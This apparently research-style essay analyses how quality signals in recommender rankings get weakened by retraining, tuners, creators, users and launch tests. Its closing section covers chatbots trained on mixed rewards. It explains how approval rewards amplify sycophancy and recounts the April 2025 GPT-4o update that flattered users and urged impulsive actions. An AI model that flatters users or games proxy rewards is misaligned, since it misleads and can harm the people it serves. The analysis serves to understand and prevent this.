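*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources. A machine maximizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes, so it can always improve the proxy by taking resources from one that the proxy omits. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

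Their main theorem adds conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a content recommender whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy that the system optimizes includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources toward the proxy, total value rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement quality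 reach about 7.07 and the other two reach zero. Total value is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

Adding a quality score puts one more attribute into the proxy but still leaves others out, so the theorem gives the cancellation claim some support. But the theorem relies on strong assumptions, namely that the machine optimizes without limit, the proxy never changes, and the omitted attributes can decline a lot. A ranker chooses among posts that already exist, which limits the damage it can do in any one feed. The theorem also compares the final state with the starting state, whereas a platform needs to know whether its feed is better with the quality term than without it. Optimizing for engagement and quality together can produce a bad feed that is still better than one optimized for engagement alone.

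Another of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems is more encouraging. If the machine doesn't waste resources and the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, meaning those that add the most value per unit of resources spent on them, then any sufficiently small improvement in the proxy also improves total value. At the start of the example, sensitivity is 0.50 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The designer should change the proxy as the sensitivities change, which in the example means before all four attributes reach 5. A platform could apply this by regularly checking what its quality measure has begun to miss. But "small" refers to how far the system moves from its starting point, and a platform that gives quality a small weight may still be optimizing engagement as hard as it can.

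The effect of a small weight depends on something simpler. By the near-tie argument for blending, a small weight ε raises measured quality by about kε. Let b be the average rise in true quality for each unit of measured quality, among the posts that change places:

true quality gained ≈ bkε

In the earlier example with a million feeds, a weight of 0.05 gained 8,000 units of measured quality. If b is 0.2, the true gain is 1,600 units. An imperfect measure therefore reduces the benefit of a small weight, but eliminates it only if b is zero and does harm only if b is negative.

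The danger is that b may be lower among the posts that change places than among posts in general, because a ranker disproportionately picks posts that the classifier overrates. A platform can check this by asking raters to compare the posts the quality term brought in with the ones it pushed out.

### Retraining on what users skip

The quality weight affects which posts users see, and therefore the logs on which engineers train the next ranker. Suppose a video app shows an average of six health videos in every 100, and users finish 24% of them. The platform adds five curated health videos per 100, and users finish only 12% of those. Engineers retrain the ranker every week on the previous week's log. The ranker doesn't distinguish curated health videos from ordinary ones, so it estimates a single completion rate for all of them and shows ordinary health videos in proportion to that rate.

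After the first week, the estimated rate is:

(6 × 24% + 5 × 12%) / 11 = 18.5%

The ranker responds by cutting ordinary health videos from 6 to 4.6. If the curated videos have guaranteed places, they stay at five. If they got into the feed only through a bonus added to their scores, they lose ground too. In this example, assume they fall in the same proportion:

| Week | Guaranteed places: curated + ordinary | Total | Score bonus: curated + ordinary | Total |
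|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 + 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 + 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 + 6.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 + 6.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 + 4.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 + 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 3 and later | 5.0 + 4.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 + 4.6 | 8.5 |

Adding five videos produces a lasting gain of 3.4 with guaranteed places and 2.5 with the bonus. The guarantee protects the curated videos but not the ordinary health videos, so an auditor who counted only the guaranteed places would find all five added videos and miss any loss of ordinary ones.

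Retraining can also amplify the addition. If users finish 36% of the curated videos, the total settles at 12.2 with guaranteed places and 13.5 with the bonus, so users see more than the original 11. Retraining moves the model's predictions toward what users do, so it offsets the addition when curated items do worse than the model predicted and amplifies it when they do better. The usual premise, that curated items earn less engagement than the ranker's other choices, is therefore not enough to show that retraining will offset the addition. If the model already predicted that users would finish 12% of curated videos, and they do, retraining doesn't change that prediction.

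Engineers can prevent much of this offsetting by marking inserted items in the log, so that the model learns a separate rate for them, or by leaving those items out of the training data. They can also test whether people skip a video because of the video itself or because the system showed it to the wrong users. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), a Netflix framework, addresses the related problem of separating an item's own performance from the recommender's. It adds an exploration component, which shows some items partly to learn about them, and uses the results to do this. It also estimates how much engagement would be lost if the model dropped an item from its pool.

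The retrained predictor learns how users respond to health videos. But its training still doesn't reward it for weakening the quality signal, so any cancellation is a side effect.

### Tuning the weight automatically

A system that adjusts the quality weight to maximize engagement can cancel the signal directly. Near the engagement optimum, a small weight ε loses about kε²/2 of engagement, so the loss grows at a rate of kε as the weight rises. A tuner that moves the weight against this slope, with a step size of η, follows the rule:

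new ε = (1 − ηk)ε

If ηk is 0.1, a weight of 0.10 falls to 0.035 after ten rounds and 0.012 after twenty. The tuner controls this weight, so it can weaken the quality signal directly. In this design the tuner does learn, but only that a smaller weight produces more engagement.

If the quality score improves engagement, as survey predictions did at Meta, the tuner would instead keep the weight at whatever level produced the most engagement. It would give up any further gains in quality that lowered engagement. To protect those gains, engineers can put the weight outside the tuner's control or set a floor for quality, as YouTube's Learned Ranking Function does for its secondary objectives.

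### Rewarding long-term engagement

Reinforcement learning can offset a quality signal without changing its weight, by changing who sees the curated items and when. Suppose a platform must show 1,000 curated videos, and each one shortens the session by an average of two minutes for an absorbed viewer but only 0.1 minutes for someone who is about to leave. If the platform divides the videos equally between the two groups, it loses 1,050 minutes of viewing, compared with 100 if it shows them all to people who are about to leave. A system that maximizes total viewing time will tend to learn the second arrangement, and the platform will still meet its quota.

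LinkedIn's widget system met a required minimum number of impressions in much the same way without reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, a system can also do this over time, for instance by saving curated videos for the end of a session. This too is learning, because training rewards the system for finding placements where the curated items have little effect on viewing.

A long enough horizon could have the opposite effect. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, for example, reduced watch time at first but not in the long run. A system that optimized watch time over only the first three weeks would learn to bring those videos back, while one that optimized it over the whole year might learn to demote more of them.

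### Subscriptions that Facebook discounted

Two field experiments appear to disagree about how rankers treat material added from outside. For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) recruited 37,494 American Facebook users in February and March 2018 and randomly offered them subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, up to four conservative ones, or none. Participants subscribed by liking an outlet's page and were not paid to do so. About half of those who received an offer accepted at least one outlet. Facebook's ranker then selected which of the outlets' posts to show them.

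A browser extension recorded what appeared in the feed. For 1,059 participants who had received offers, Levy broke down exposure over the next two weeks into three factors:

posts seen from the outlets = new subscriptions × share of the feed per subscription × total posts seen

| | Outlets on the user's own side | Outlets on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| New subscriptions | 2.04 | 1.54 |
| Share of the feed per subscription | 1.43% | 0.97% |
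| Total posts seen | 2,292 | 2,043 |
| Posts seen from the outlets | about 67 | about 30 |

Each subscription to an outlet on the other side therefore added a share of the feed about a third smaller than a subscription to one on the user's own side. This difference in ranking accounts for about 40% of the gap between 67 posts and 30. Differences in subscriptions account for 27%, differences in time on Facebook for 10%, and combinations of the three for the rest.

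Facebook's ranker probably used signals that correlate with politics, such as the user's past behavior, friends and other subscriptions. Levy doesn't argue that Facebook deliberately ranked posts by politics. The ranking gap was already large in the first week and grew slightly in the second, which suggests that the ranker was learning from users' reactions but also predicted less interest in the other side's posts from the start. People who received offers from the other side's outlets also seemed to use Facebook less, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. If the effect is real, a platform that maximizes engagement has a reason to show fewer posts from those outlets.

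Even so, the ranker reduced the effect of these subscriptions without eliminating it. People who had been offered the other side's outlets saw about 30 posts from them, while control group members saw fewer than three over the same period. The experiment is also only an analogy for a quality signal, because the offers added political variety and an outlet on the other side isn't necessarily better.

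### News that nobody watched

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed the ranker's data directly by playing extra news videos. They first tested this on 8,600 automated accounts that replayed the viewing histories of 215 real people. One extra video raised the share of news in the recommendations to 1.27 times its earlier level, and 20 raised it to 2.9 times.

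They then recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a four-week experiment between November 2022 and January 2023. After a week of observation, a browser extension played news videos in a hidden tab for one group for two weeks, one video every ten minutes while the browser was open. The videos came from 39 outlets with high reliability ratings. A quarter were from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning outlets, and half from the center. A second group saw banners about the benefits of news, and a control group saw no change. The analysis covers the 1,188 people who used YouTube enough during the study, including 430 in the hidden-video group and 336 in the control group.

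| Group with hidden news videos | Week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 | Week 4, after the playing stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

In the control group, news made up 7.7% of recommendations and 3.6% of viewing during weeks 2 and 3. The fourth week provides the most convincing evidence because no hidden video could have counted as watched then. That week, the treated group still watched 0.25 more news videos per active day than the control group. The banners had no significant effect, and watching more news had no detectable effect on political attitudes or the accuracy of people's beliefs.

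Yu and colleagues also estimated how recommendations and viewing influenced each other from one day to the next. When news's share of recommendations rose by one percentage point, its share of viewing rose by 0.16 points the next day. A one-point rise in its share of viewing was followed by a rise of only 0.02 points in its share of recommendations. Recommendations and viewing therefore reinforced each other, but the ranker responded only weakly to changes in viewing.

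The Facebook and YouTube results are compatible because the two rankers responded to different evidence. YouTube's system treated the hidden videos as viewing, so the user appeared to have taken up news. Facebook's system had the user's real history, which apparently showed little interest in the other side's outlets. The comparisons also differed, since Levy compared two kinds of added outlets, both of which became more visible, while Yu and colleagues compared added news with no addition.

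A platform that inserts curated items is closer to Facebook's situation, because its logs will include every time a user actually skips one. The YouTube experiment mainly shows that an engagement ranker will recommend more news when its records indicate an interest in it. It's unclear how long the increase would last. In the fourth week, news made up 19% of recommendations but less than 9% of viewing, and the ranker might have learned from that gap to recommend less news. For most participants, that week also fell over Christmas or New Year, when people may watch less news anyway.

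### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A more recent study, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), tracks the effects of a single inserted video over two months. One of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign from April 29 to May 6, 2022, using sleep reminders, short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was time to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a constant to the reminders' scores for a random 10% of users, and removed the boost for each user once one had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

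The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The boost changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user receives each day.

Luo and colleagues call the mechanism "forced exploration". On their account, the ranker had shown some users too little celebrity-related content to collect evidence that they liked it. The boost supplied that evidence, and after later updates the ranker showed more related content. This matches the case in which users finish 36% of the curated videos and retraining amplifies the addition. But here amplification defeated the campaign's purpose, because more appealing videos kept people awake. A platform that checked only whether its promoted content had survived retraining would have counted the campaign as a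 success.

The researchers infer this learning from changes in the feed, not from the model itself. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations going to games was 3.9% higher than in the control group, while the share going to current affairs was 1.3% lower. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%, from 2.03% of the feed to about 2.04%, a small gain for the category the campaign had promoted. Luo and colleagues reply that the categories that gained most already tended to appear alongside celebrity content in users' feeds. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranker doesn't control, didn't change. This counts against the idea that the celebrities simply made people fonder of the app.

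Still, people who stay up later may want different videos, and a ranker that followed their tastes would produce a similar shift. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The estimates imply that a single video of under 30 seconds nearly doubled late-night use that week among people who saw a reminder because of the boost. Forced exploration is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

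Other recent research on retraining loops relies on simulation. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) lists platforms' restrictions, short observation periods and results that others can't reproduce among the reasons. In its simulated online store, the loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on fewer products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated shopping and music streaming and found that when people adopted recommendations at a fixed rate, the variety of what each person consumed declined over time. Both simulations retrain their recommenders periodically, but they measure variety and concentration, so they don't show whether a ranker offsets a quality signal.

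A direct test would give two random groups of users the same curated items in the same guaranteed places. Engineers would retrain one group's ranker on logs that include those items and the other's on logs that leave them out. If the first ranker then showed fewer similar items in the rest of the feed than the second, the difference would measure how much retraining had offset the signal. Each group would need its own model, because a shared one would apply what it learned from one group to the other's feeds. None of these experiments or simulations makes that comparison.

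## How creators, users and product teams offset the signal

People can weaken a quality signal even if the ranker doesn't learn. Creators change what they make, users change how they use the feed, and product teams decide how strong to make the signal and whether to keep it. None of them has to oppose the signal to weaken it, and some of their responses strengthen it.

### Better work or better imitation

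A creator can raise a quality score by making better items or by copying the features that raise it. If a classifier gives higher scores to health videos that cite sources, one creator may read the research while another spends five minutes adding a list of references that nobody has checked. Both get the same increase in score.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this choice as a game. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality, q, and how much clickbait or other "gaming", g, to put into it. In the simplest version:

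user's benefit = q − g/t + α

engagement = q + g

creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for gaming, α is the benefit of an item that took no effort, and γ, which is less than 1, is the effort gaming takes relative to quality. Users ignore items with a negative benefit, so the platform shows the user the most engaging item with a benefit of at least zero. Being shown is worth 1 to the creator.

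Clickbait raises engagement as much as quality does and takes less effort, so creators use as much of it as users will tolerate. To add more without losing users, they have to add quality too. The main result is that clickbait and quality rise together, and the most engaging items have a lot of both.

With two creators, t = 1 and α = 1, the model gives these averages for the item the user sees:

| Ranking rule | Quality | Gaming | User's benefit |
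|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, gaming free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, gaming half as costly as quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality alone, perfectly measured | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

If users all have the same tolerance for gaming, they do worse under engagement ranking than under random choice, because creators compete away nearly all of the benefit. When tolerance varies, engagement ranking sometimes serves users better than random choice, but it can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. Creators then split up to serve separate audiences, and each has less reason to invest in quality.

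The same example suggests why a small quality weight might not change what creators make. Suppose the platform measures q perfectly and gives it a weight of w:

score = (1 − w)(q + g) + wq = q + (1 − w)g

A unit of gaming now adds 1 − w to the score and still costs γ, so it remains the cheaper way to gain a point until w exceeds 1 − γ. If gaming costs a tenth as much as quality, the quality weight has to pass 0.9, and below that creators make exactly the same items as before. If each unit of gaming also adds r points to the quality score, and r is greater than γ, no weight makes quality the cheaper option. The signal's effect therefore depends mostly on how much it costs to fake a point of quality compared with earning one.

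This bleak result depends on all creators being alike and caring only about being shown. Some journalists refuse to write clickbait, and even a small weight on quality moves their existing work up the feed. The model also assumes that users can recognize a worthless item before they open it. Users do seem to punish clickbait eventually. The Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021) describes a study of more than 2 million tweets and Facebook posts by media outlets, which found that clickbait stopped increasing interactions on Facebook once it passed about 21% of an outlet's posts.

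Immorlica and colleagues tested their main prediction on survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. Tweets whose authors seemed angrier tended to have more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The researchers treat anger as gaming and likes as a measure of quality. But likes are a form of engagement, so the test may show only that anger attracts likes.

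### What publishers did when the ranking changed

In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its ranking to show people more high-quality news. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs compared German newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions and found that the papers responded by posting about 30% more substantive political news. In this case, the creators amplified the signal. They may have just posted more of the political articles they were already printing, but that still gave the ranker more serious news to show.

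Facebook's 2018 change favored posts that inspired "meaningful social interactions", which the company said was meant to improve people's experience, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. But creators could also get interactions by making people angry. According to internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021), some European political parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. In the Columbia Journalism Review's summary of the same reporting, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and parties were turning toward outrage and sensationalism. These accounts come from memos and don't establish how large the shift was.

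On July 19, 2022, Facebook announced that it was reducing political content in feeds, partly by giving less weight to shares and comments on it. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, compared the print headlines of major US newspapers with their Facebook posts for the same articles, using phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress to measure slant. In the three weeks after the announcement, the average post got 27% fewer views, while engagement per view didn't change significantly. Newspapers posted as often as before and with the same emotional tone, but the slant of their posts moved closer to that of their print headlines. For each unit of slant in the print headline, the gap between headline and post shrank from 0.71 to 0.41.

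Editors evidently can respond to a ranking change within weeks, but it is less clear that they became more neutral. Shen also found that stories with strongly slanted print headlines got more slanted posts after the announcement, relative to other stories. Editors can move posts closer to print by dropping partisan phrases they used to add for Facebook, or by keeping ones they used to remove. Shen estimates that changes to the algorithm could eliminate about 90% of the slant that outlets add online, but that figure comes from a model of how readers, Facebook and outlets behave, not from the announcement's measured effect.

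### Changing the score or hiding it

A platform can keep changing its quality measure so that imitators fall behind. In *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016), Facebook told publishers to avoid headlines that withhold essential information or exaggerate, and said it would keep updating how it identified them. This approach is sensible because honest publishers can follow the principle without knowing how the classifier works, which imitators have to guess.

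This work has to be ongoing, though. Bevendorff (2024) tracked product review spam in search results for a year and found that ranking updates, especially Google's, helped only temporarily. Frequent changes also hurt producers who are trying to comply. Google warns that if a site fixes its problems after a spam update, it may not improve until automated systems have detected over a period of months that it follows the rules.

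Concealing the measure makes imitation harder, but it also hinders outside audits and leaves good producers unsure what is being measured. Immorlica and colleagues give a different argument for disclosure, suggesting that publishing the ranking metric could raise the average quality of what people see by making gaming easier. In their model with identical users, creators must offset extra clickbait with extra quality. But in the example above, reducing the effort of gaming to zero raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67 and lowers the user's benefit from 0.08 to zero, because the additional clickbait more than cancels the gain. There are better reasons for disclosure. A platform that fears imitation would do better to score things that are hard to fake, such as whether a rater who checked the references found that they supported the claims.

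### Users who skip, search or leave

Users can respond to an altered feed by skipping the new items, searching for what they now see less of, or leaving. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied a much larger intervention than adding a quality signal, but the results help to separate these responses. The experiment took place on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users, which Kalra calls "TipTop". Kalra's slides for an earlier project, *Elections, Leader Identity and Hate Speech*, use data from ShareChat, which fits this description, but Kalra doesn't say in either source that TipTop is ShareChat.

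In February 2023 the platform stopped personalizing the feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users and kept 6 million others as a control group. It replaced what it had learned about each treated user's tastes with random numbers close to the average, so people who liked extreme material saw less of it and people who avoided it saw more. The main analysis covers the first month and 231,814 active users of the Hindi version, of whom 63,041 were treated. Kalra counted a post as toxic if Google's Perspective classifier scored it above 0.2, and was mainly concerned with attacks on India's Muslim minority.

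| Outcome in the first month | Change from control group |
|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| All posts viewed | −14% |
| Time on the platform | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | +18% |

Time spent fell by more than views, so people seem to have spent about a quarter less time on each post. That is what one would expect if they were skipping posts that didn't interest them, though the experiment didn't measure skipping directly.

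They were also more likely to share the toxic posts they did see. If sharing had fallen in proportion to viewing, it would have dropped by 27% instead of 20%, so the higher rate of sharing offset about a quarter of the effect. Kalra concludes that users seek out content that matches their tastes. It's also possible that people like to forward a certain number of such posts to friends and had fewer to choose from.

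Searching explains very little. Treated users searched more, but posts found that way made up only 0.01% of views and 0.004% of shares.

Users leaving the platform, or at least using it less, mattered much more. The fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic saw 49% fewer toxic posts during the month than similar users in the control group, who saw 38. They also viewed 23% fewer posts of all kinds, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. Judging by the averages, roughly half of the overall fall in toxic views came from a less toxic mix of posts and half from people viewing fewer posts. The abstract of a later talk, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026), attributes the fall mainly to reduced use by the people most interested in toxic content. Some of the toxic viewing may therefore have moved from TipTop to other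 platforms.

The fifth of users with the least toxic feeds saw 13 toxic posts instead of 10, but didn't share more of them. In the survey of more than 8,000 people, treated and control users showed no difference in political attitudes.

In the registration, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, Kalra (2023) planned to randomize 4 million users by neighborhood or village, but the paper reports 8 million randomized individually, and the difference is unexplained. The experiment is so large that chance is unlikely to explain the main results, but they are a poor guide to how many people a modest quality signal would drive away, because random feeds are dull. Kalra's simulations suggest that when at least 80% of the feed is random, toxic sharing falls mainly because people leave, but when 60% is random, it falls mainly because they share differently.

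Users don't always offset the signal. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on these platforms and saw fewer ads, but what they wrote also became less toxic, which would reinforce the change for everyone who reads it.

One remedy is a limit that applies however users respond. For example, a platform could cap the number of toxic posts in anyone's feed, or keep showing curated items to people who skip them. Such a limit stops users from retraining their feeds, but it overrides what they evidently want and can't stop them from leaving. The cap also requires the company to say which posts are toxic. TipTop randomized everything partly to avoid targeting particular posts and being accused of partisanship.

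The direct loss of revenue may be smaller than the 35% drop in time spent suggests. Kalra estimates that extending the random feed to all users would have lost the company about 4 million rupees (roughly $48,000) in advertising in the first month. This estimate includes only the missing views, not the future value of users who don't come back. Kalra recommends regulating all platforms together so that people can't just switch, but a common limit would also spread any mistake in the definition of "toxic" to every feed.

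### The "bad for the world" experiments

Facebook's product teams weakened a quality signal in 2020. According to Roose and colleagues, a team had trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" in the company's surveys, and used it to demote those posts.

With the strong version, people saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened the app less often. Facebook calls each opening a session, and its executives watch the number of sessions closely. The team wrote in an internal summary that the results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and that this had prompted a different approach.

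In the second experiment, the team demoted more posts, but less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds than under the first version, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and the company approved this version.

The choice wasn't necessarily cynical, because spreading the demotion over more posts is good engineering. By the near-tie argument, demoting twice as many posts half as strongly can produce the same gain in quality with half the loss of engagement. In this case, however, some of the gain was lost too. Roose and colleagues give no figures for either experiment, so we can't tell how much of the benefit the approved version kept.

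Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its impact on time spent, and that the employees who talked to the reporters had no decision-making authority. His statement can be true without answering the criticism. Sessions and time spent are different measures, and a company can reject changes that lower a measure even if it never makes a change solely to raise it.

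Concerns other than engagement could also stop a proposal. Facebook's staff built a classifier for "hate bait", posts that break no rule but attract many hateful comments. The company used it on groups but not on pages, after the policy team found that it would mainly affect right-wing publishers, two people told the reporters. Facebook's Guy Rosen disputed this. He said that demoting pages could unfairly punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that opponents could get a page demoted by spamming it with toxic comments. The second objection is fair, since such spamming would be another way to game the measure.

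### How launch tests select weak doses

Nobody at a company has to want a weak signal for its launch tests to produce one. Suppose a full-strength demotion lowers sessions by 0.4%, and the company blocks any change that causes a statistically significant drop. The test has a standard error of 0.1%, so a measured loss of about 0.2% is enough to block a launch. When the loss grows with the square of the dose, as in the near-tie argument, the team faces these odds:

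| Dose | Quality gained | True loss of sessions | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Half | 50 | 0.1% | 83% |
| Quarter | 25 | 0.025% | 96% |

A team that keeps halving the quality signal's strength until it passes the engagement test will almost always launch at half the original strength or less. That strength depends on how small a loss the test can detect, not on anyone's decision about the right amount. If the test includes four times as many users, the half-strength signal's chance of passing falls to 48%, so measuring engagement more precisely leads to a weaker quality signal.

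A launch test lasting only a week or two would probably have led YouTube to reject its demotion of tabloid-style videos, because the benefits appeared only later.

Product teams can also gradually offset an existing quality signal by launching changes that pass their tests. Suppose 20 successful launches each raise engagement but lower survey-measured quality by 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting one such decline would take more than 150,000 survey answers per group, while clicks are easy to count. After all 20, quality has fallen by 0.2 standard deviations, even though every test looked fine and nobody changed the weight on the quality signal.

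This selection isn't inevitable, because companies sometimes decide in advance to accept a loss of engagement. Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers, regulators, app stores, the press and ethics among the reasons that platforms care about quality. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise the rank of political posts. Two other platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop also ranked political and health content differently. The quality signal is most likely to get little weight where a quality team has to justify each launch by the engagement team's measure.

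### Holding a company to its dose

The simplest protection against this selection is a decision rule written down before the test. The company might promise to launch the demotion if views of "bad for the world" posts fall by at least 10% and sessions fall by no more than 0.5%. The full dose in the example would meet the second condition 84% of the time. Someone still has to choose the numbers, and the rule can commit the company to a change with an unforeseen side effect. An exception for such cases is reasonable if the company has to record its reasons.

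A long holdout gives effects time to appear, but it has to include the right groups. If Facebook had kept some users without any demotion, it would have learned whether the weak version helped. To learn whether sessions would have recovered under the strong version, it would have had to keep a group on that version for a year, with executives tolerating what looked like a losing product.

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, which a group of researchers and policy experts published in March 2025, would make several of these protections compulsory. It proposes that platforms:

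- continuously run holdout experiments of 12 months or more, publish the aggregate results and submit them to an independent audit;
- disclose the data and weights that their recommender systems use, and how they measure long-term value to users;
- disclose the metrics by which they judge the product teams responsible for those systems.

The last proposal, disclosing how product teams are rewarded, may be the most useful here, though it gets the least attention. Publishing the signal's weight doesn't show whether the team in charge of it earns bonuses for increasing sessions. Disclosure is also easier than running a year-long experiment, although a company could respond by keeping its official metrics respectable and rewarding growth informally.

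Under the holdout proposal, an auditor could confirm the published total and still not know whether the quality signal had survived, because a typical holdout group goes without a whole year of changes and the total combines their effects. The rule would work better if it required a separate holdout for each major quality term, but that would be more expensive and keep more users on old versions. Auditors also need access to confidential data, and they can more easily check whether a company met its own definition of long-term value than whether the definition was any good.

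The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and pay for yearly independent audits. But the explanation gives much less detail than the actual weights would, so a company can halve the weight on a quality signal while keeping the explanation accurate.

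## Mixed rewards in chatbots trained on user feedback

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train a language model on several rewards at once. One reward may predict whether the user will approve of a response, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button. Others may come from written rules, paid raters or models trained to judge responses. The approval reward is a form of predicted engagement, and the others are quality signals.

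During this training, the model writes responses, the reward models score them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The combined reward for a response y to a prompt x is typically a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁ · approval(x, y) + w₂ · helpfulness(x, y) + w₃ · safety(x, y)

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The formula has the same form as a blended feed score. But unlike the engagement model in a simple feed, a chatbot trains on the combined score and writes its own output. Training can therefore lead it to produce a new kind of response that scores well on every term in a way nobody intended.

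### Why a small approval weight can matter

The best-known risk is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a learned reward makes it more common. They start from a standard result about where such training ideally ends up:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(βr(x, y))

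Here β is the optimization pressure, or how strongly training favors high rewards over staying close to the original model. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. At low pressure, this happens when agreement earns a higher average reward.

Take an invented case in which a user states a false belief. Before training, the model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. The mistake is hard to spot, so the helpfulness judge scores the correction only 0.1 higher. The approval model scores agreement 0.6 higher. Helpfulness has a weight of 1:

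| Optimization pressure β | Agreement with no approval reward | Agreement with approval weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 13% | 27% |
| 10 | 8% | 36% |
| 20 | 3% | 55% |

An approval weight of 0.3 adds 0.18 to the reward for agreeing, which is more than the 0.1 the judge adds for correcting. With any weight below about 0.17, training would still reduce agreement, but more slowly. Above that, more training makes the model worse, even if the weight stays the same. The largest safe weight for approval therefore depends on how well the quality signal recognizes mistakes. If the judge had scored the correction 0.5 higher, training with a weight of 0.3 would still have reduced agreement.

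The formula also implies that training changes little if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, because there is hardly any agreement to amplify. But under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing responses earn lower rewards on average. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps were common and caused the models' behavior to drift in every configuration tested.

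### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users noticeably more. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and liked by users. The update added another signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

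Here OpenAI added an engagement-like signal, which diluted the established quality signal. OpenAI doesn't give the weights, but it calls the quality signal primary, which suggests that the added signal's weight was fairly small.

The company had several chances to catch the problem before launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on prepared prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
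| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. But its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. The tests were therefore likely to show a good result whether or not the answers had improved. The company overruled the experts' impressions, which were the most independent evidence available.

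By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

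The episode is good evidence that mixed rewards can fail in ways that ordinary tests miss. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without that data and says that memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

### Flattery that user feedback doesn't explain

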